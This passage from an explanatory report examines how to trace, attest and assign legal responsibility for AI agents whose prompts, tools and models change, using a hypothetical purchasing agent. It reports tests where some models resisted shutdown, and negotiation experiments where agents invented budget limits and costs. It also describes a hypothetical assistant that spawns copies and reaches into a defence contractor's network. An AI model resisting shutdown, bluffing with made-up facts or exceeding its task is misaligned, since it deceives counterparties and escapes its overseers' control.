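The verifier then reports whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or impossible to determine. Separately, it reports whether the machine's evidence is good ("attested"), shows a mismatch ("contested") or is out of date ("expired"). Of the nine possible combinations, the most worrying is an authorised action with contested evidence, because the record looks normal but the machine was running something other than what the operator declared.

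Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved measurements and a fresh number | Attested |
| A different measurement in place of the model's | Contested |
| Old evidence in reply to a new number | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with genuine evidence | Rejected |

The test showed that the steps fit together, but it used a program in place of the security chip and an invented value in place of a real model's hash. The agent's record was also artificial and always authorised, so the test covered only three of the nine combinations. Sokolov states these limits and plans a test with real hardware and a real model.

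In the fourth case, the forger replaced the outcome after the chip had signed. If the software had recorded a false outcome before the chip signed, the signature would have covered it and the check would have passed. The investigator would still need the payment service's record of the amount. Since purchasing-01 uses a commercial model, the manufacturer's machine would also have no model to measure.

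The signature also doesn't show that the model would make the same decision again. Sokolov explains that an exact repeat would also require the machine to record the state of its random number generator and do its arithmetic in the same order.

### What the records reveal about people

Records that help an investigator trace an agent also help others trace the person using it. These records can contain the person's aims and limits as well as their actions. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The request would reveal much more than a list of the airline websites they visited.

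Companies have similar reasons to worry. A seller that received purchasing-01's trace number and chain of agents could estimate the size of the manufacturer's project and see which other agents had worked on it. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that companies already use this kind of tracing data to profile customer accounts.

They suggest several ways to limit the exposure. The public log could hold only a hash of a conversation while the company keeps the text. An agent could use a different identifier with each service, or encrypt the shared one so that only a chosen auditor can read it. It could also replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless number at the company's border and keep the key to that number in its own store. The IETF draft advises services to log a token's hash or number instead of the whole token.

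Someone can work out hashed content if it is easy to guess. If the only secret in a record is an amount in whole euros up to 5,000, a seller can hash all 5,000 possibilities and find the match in well under a second. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret and doesn't lose it. The registration still reveals that something happened at a certain time.

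The other measures make investigators depend more on the company they are investigating. If purchasing-01 has a different identifier at every seller, an auditor needs the manufacturer's help to connect its orders. An independent custodian could hold the key instead, but the manufacturer would then have to trust the custodian with its purchasing plans.

The manufacturer must also decide how long to keep the hashed texts. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave retention and redaction to later guidance. If the manufacturer deletes prompts and notes after 90 days to protect its employees and suppliers, and a supplier disputes the 09:54 payment in the fourth month, the investigator will have the hash of the note purchasing-01 read but no way to find out what it said.

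## Legal responsibility for an agent that has changed

Suppose the investigator works out which configuration of purchasing-01 made the 09:54 payment, and finds that the €1,200 went to a thief. The genuine supplier still expects its money, so the loss falls first on the manufacturer, which may try to recover it from whoever caused the mistake. Courts have long held companies liable for what their employees do, but they have much less experience with an agent whose prompt, tools and model changed within an hour, each under a different company's control.

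### Identifying the people and identifying the AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity that the law may need. Thin identity ties an agent's actions to a person or company that a court can hold responsible. Thick identity singles out the AI itself, as a unit with lasting and reasonably consistent goals.

In their example, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents, which use an outside mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

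With thin identity, a court could find the person behind each agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that this won't be enough, because an owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't check every decision, since people use agents to avoid making every decision themselves. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee as well as any manager who should have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to act directly on AI agents as well as their owners. A fine could deter an agent that feels no fear, as long as the agent pursued a goal and the fine made that goal harder to reach.

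A penalty must also reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for Betty's offences. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, a court has to treat them as one unit, because Anna would happily take the blame and give Betty her money. Similarly, with two copies of purchasing-01 after 09:52, whether penalizing one would influence the other depends on whether they share a goal.

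Evidence on how models treat their copies is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which some models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. The effect was fairly small, and other changes in wording also altered the results.

They list six reasons why thick identity is hard to establish:

- An agent can start a swarm of copies.
- Models from different companies can work together on one task.
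- An owner can replace an agent's parts one by one.
- Some agents exist only for a few seconds.
- A copy may share only some of the original's memory and instructions.
- Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, and its behaviour can mislead.

The five tests of sameness that engineers use don't measure goals directly. According to Arbel and colleagues, an agent's goals come from its training, its system prompt, the user's request and its surroundings, so the prompt edit at 09:30 and the new model at 09:38 could each change what purchasing-01 is trying to do.

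### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp (short for algorithmic corporation), rather than trying to solve these six problems. People would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose the owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record.

An A-corp would work like this:

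1. The owners register the company, and a public registry stores its number, its owners and its public keys.
2. An AI manager receives the master private key.
3. The manager gives other agents tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100.
4. A bank or seller checks each agent's signature and limits against the registry.
5. The law treats every action signed with a valid key or token as the company's own.

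An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job. Under the last rule, an A-corp couldn't use that defence, because the law wouldn't recognise any separate agent inside it.

Suppose the manufacturer's owners put €30,000 into an A-corp that does their purchasing. If purchasing-01 orders goods for €4,000 and doesn't pay, the seller can sue the A-corp without finding out which model or prompt placed the order. If the seller loses €50,000, it can normally recover no more than the A-corp has. Arbel and colleagues favour this limit because it would encourage people to use the system. A court could still make the owners pay if they had left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud.

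They expect that the law will eventually have to require agents that deal with the public to register. A customer can refuse to trade with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian can't choose which AI drives the car that hits them. Some businesses would also prefer not to know whom they are dealing with.

### Why an A-corp might keep its agents in order

Arbel and colleagues use what they call the resource constraint thesis to argue that the A-corp would produce thick identity. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources, above all the computing power to run. If the A-corp holds those resources, a manager that lets them go to waste can't achieve its goal.

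Suppose one agent is trying to book a user's flight to Istanbul and another is trying to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent has the master key, it has good reason not to share it. It might let the Copenhagen agent look up taxis to the airport, and give that agent more authority once it has proved reliable. A manager that trusts the wrong agent will lose money, and an A-corp that keeps doing so will close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose agents work towards consistent goals, even if nobody outside the company knows how many agents there are.

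This plausibly explains how ordinary firms stay together, but no A-corps exist to test it on. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. It is evidence that a model can take a penalty into account, but a company of agents would have to do so for years while its members changed. Closure also comes too late to protect customers who lost money before the company failed.

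If Purchasing-01 were the manager, it could guard the master key against other agents, but it couldn't prevent the model provider from replacing its model at 09:38, because the provider doesn't need a token to do that. The A-corp would still be the same company in the registry, with the same assets, but a manager with different goals would be running it. A seller could still sue the company. A fine from last month might have less influence on the new manager, although it could learn about the fine from the company's records and would have the same assets to lose.

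### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues use "want" and "goal" only to describe behaviour. This is their reply to the possible objection that software can't fear a fine.

Another concern is that an AI might behave well until it had enough money to do serious harm. Supporters of A-corps reply that a court can see and seize an A-corp's money, and that an AI with a legal way to earn would have less to gain from crime. Other A-corps that profited from trade would also have a reason to resist a rogue one. These replies are weaker for an agent that could do enormous damage at once, because a court can only seize its assets afterwards.

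A-corps might also become rich at people's expense. Arbel and colleagues point out that someone will profit from AI in any case, perhaps a few developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The writer Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI access to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that named owners and revocable access would restrain them.

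They also criticise the bill for leaving out those safeguards. The bill would make an automated company liable for harm its agents cause and require the company's name to include the word "Automatizada". But without a registry of keys and owners, a victim might not be able to find out which company's agent was responsible.

### Responsibility without a new legal person

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can hold people and companies responsible for an AI's conduct without making the AI a legal person. They start from existing law on contracts and on people who act for others.

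Courts usually judge a contract by what the parties said and did, not by what they privately intended. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a US case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because the buyer had reasonably taken it seriously. US laws on electronic commerce allow software to make contracts that no person reviews at the time. A company's decision to use the software counts as its intention to contract.

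If the manufacturer presents purchasing-01 as its buyer, a seller who reasonably relies on that can enforce an order the manufacturer regrets. The manufacturer takes on more of the risk as it gives the agent more discretion.

Gervais and Nay report two experiments on what a company should expect from such an agent. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a small web service while the test environment introduced faults. It sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents made up budget limits and costs that weren't in their instructions. Under US law, a company is generally responsible for false statements its agent makes while acting within the agent's authority, so the manufacturer could be liable for purchasing-01's bluffs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the initial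 evaluation, with little human direction. Neither experiment tested whether an agent keeps its goal after someone changes its model or prompt.

They suggest that courts consider five things when deciding whether to treat an AI's conduct as intentional: how independently it acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. A court could reach different answers in a claim for damages and a criminal trial. It might also draw conclusions against a company that controls a system but can't explain what the system did, which gives the manufacturer a reason to keep records of purchasing-01's configuration.

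Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI partly because nobody can meaningfully punish or shame an AI, and because personhood might help people shift the blame. They compare AI to animals, whose owners can be liable for harm regardless of what the animal intended. They also warn that an AI can turn into a "different" person. An A-corp partly solves this problem, because the company keeps its assets when the AI changes. But the owners could pay themselves those assets as dividends and close the company, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge.

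### When the changes matter in court

Under both approaches, a court can identify who is legally responsible to outsiders without deciding whether the agent is the same. It would look either for a valid A-corp key or for the company purchasing-01 acted for, which is the manufacturer throughout.

The changes matter more when a court considers authority. If purchasing-01 added the payment tool without permission, the manufacturer could argue that it never authorised payments. That argument would be weak against the payment service if the manufacturer had agreed to the service's rule that purchasing-01 may pay up to €5,000.

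Notices about model changes also matter for fault, because a manufacturer that tested the old model and ignored a notice about the new one would find it harder to argue that the resulting mistake was unforeseeable.

Thick identity depends most on continuity, because a penalty aimed at the AI is useful only if whatever runs the agent afterwards still has a goal that the penalty can affect.

### How regulators judge a changed product

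Product regulators already have to decide when a changed product needs a new approval. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. The Act calls this a conformity assessment. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a later change that meets both of these conditions:

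- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
- The change affects whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

If a system continues to learn in use, changes to it don't count as substantial if the provider set them out at the original assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A customer or other company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

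Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley (2026). Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

These rules determine who must check a changed system. As Gervais and Nay note, the Act largely leaves other laws to decide who pays for harm, and the European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

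The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance. A company that makes an AI-based device can submit a predetermined change control plan setting out the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, under such a plan a company could retrain its scan-reading program to work with another brand of scanner, and release the update only if the program's accuracy stays above an agreed level.

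### The seven changes under these rules

Purchasing-01 would probably fall outside both laws, because buying packaging isn't one of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses and the agent isn't a medical device. The table applies the rules by analogy, as if a regulator had approved purchasing-01 at 09:00 to search for suppliers and read invoices.

| Change | Would it be a substantial modification? | Could an FDA-style plan cover it? |
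|---|---|---|
| 09:06 memory note | Probably not, if the assessment covered routine notes | Yes, with limits on what the agent may store |
| 09:14 tool description | Only if unplanned and it affects a requirement, such as accuracy | Yes, if the manufacturer can test the new text before use |
| 09:21 payment tool | Probably, because the agent can now spend money | No, because its intended use has changed |
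| 09:30 prompt edit | Depends on the edit | Yes, for specified kinds of edit |
| 09:38 new model version | Possibly, if unplanned | Yes, if the new version passes agreed tests first |
| 09:45 sub-agent | Probably not, if the assessed design included sub-agents | Yes, with limits on their permissions |
| 09:52 restart elsewhere | Probably not | Yes, though it may not need to |

Both rules compare the agent with what the regulator approved, so its unchanged name and key don't matter. Under both, the payment tool is a more serious change than most of the others.

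A plan for model updates could require each new version to repeat the manufacturer's 100 standard purchases without paying any unfamiliar accounts. The manufacturer should compare the results with those of the approved version to prevent gradual drift. But it can follow this plan only if it controls when the change takes effect. A provider that replaces the model behind a "latest" name, or a supplier that edits a description without notice, would leave the manufacturer no time to run the test.

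### Who should report a change

Researchers, companies and government bodies who met in Singapore in May 2026 addressed this in guidance on managing AI agents. Under its principle of traceable identity, people should be able to find out which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. The guidance divides this work among four parties.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Provide verifiable information about the model's origin and abilities, and give notice of material changes |
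| Agent developer | Build the system that issues credentials, and let agents prove who authorised them and for what |
| Deployer | Manage the credentials, and renew the attestation when the agent or its model changes |
| Cloud platform | Tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere |

The examples of a material change are further training and an upgrade in the model's capabilities. The provider would therefore have to announce the new model at 09:38 if it was more capable, and the manufacturer would have to obtain a fresh attestation for purchasing-01.

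This guidance is voluntary, and the list has no separate entry for tool suppliers. The manufacturer would have to notice the altered description at 09:14 on its own, or have a contract that requires the supplier to report the change.

### Three harmless changes and one loss

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several companies each make a change that looks harmless. Suppose purchasing-01 starts the morning with three safeguards against forged invoices. The invoice tool's description tells the model to compare account numbers with the manufacturer's records. The system prompt tells it to ask before paying a new account. The model itself tends to question unusual invoices.

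At 09:14 the tool supplier shortens the tool's description and drops the line about account numbers. At 09:30 the operator deletes the rule about new accounts because employees were getting too many questions. At 09:38 the provider introduces a model that interrupts users less often. Purchasing-01 then pays a forged invoice for €4,800.

To see how the risk builds up, suppose that each safeguard alone misses one forged invoice in ten, and that the three work independently.

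| Time | Safeguards left | Forged invoices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Three | 0.1% |
| 09:14 | Two | 1% |
| 09:30 | One | 10% |
| 09:38 | None | 100% |

Each change multiplied the risk by ten, so a company that tested only its own change against the agent from 09:00 would find that the risk rose from 0.1% to 1%. The provider's change shows the largest increase in the table only because it came last.

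Under a common legal test, a party's action is a cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. Here, restoring any one safeguard would have given a 90% chance of catching the forged invoice. All three companies therefore count as causes under this test, but a court would still have to decide which of them had been careless.

Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility by what each party controls. Developers shape how a system behaves, while the company that deploys it chooses the safeguards and the setting. They argue that no party should escape responsibility by blaming the system's autonomy. This suggests that the manufacturer should be the first to answer to the unpaid supplier, because it deleted its own rule and was the only one of the three that could test the whole agent. The provider didn't know what was in the prompt, and the tool supplier may not have known which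 model would read its description.

But the manufacturer could test the combination only if it knew about the other changes. If the provider had announced the new model two weeks earlier and the tool supplier had given no notice, the manufacturer would have a stronger claim against the tool supplier. The contracts could settle this in advance by defining which changes require notice and who pays if nobody gives it. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most suppliers of tools and components that specifies the information and help it needs from them.

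An A-corp would make things simpler for the unpaid supplier, which could claim the €4,800 from the company's assets. The A-corp would then have the same dispute with the provider and the tool supplier that the manufacturer has now.

Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund for cases where proving fault is unrealistic. An insurer could pay the supplier at once and try to recover the money from the three companies later. It would need to know what each company had changed, when, and whom it had told.
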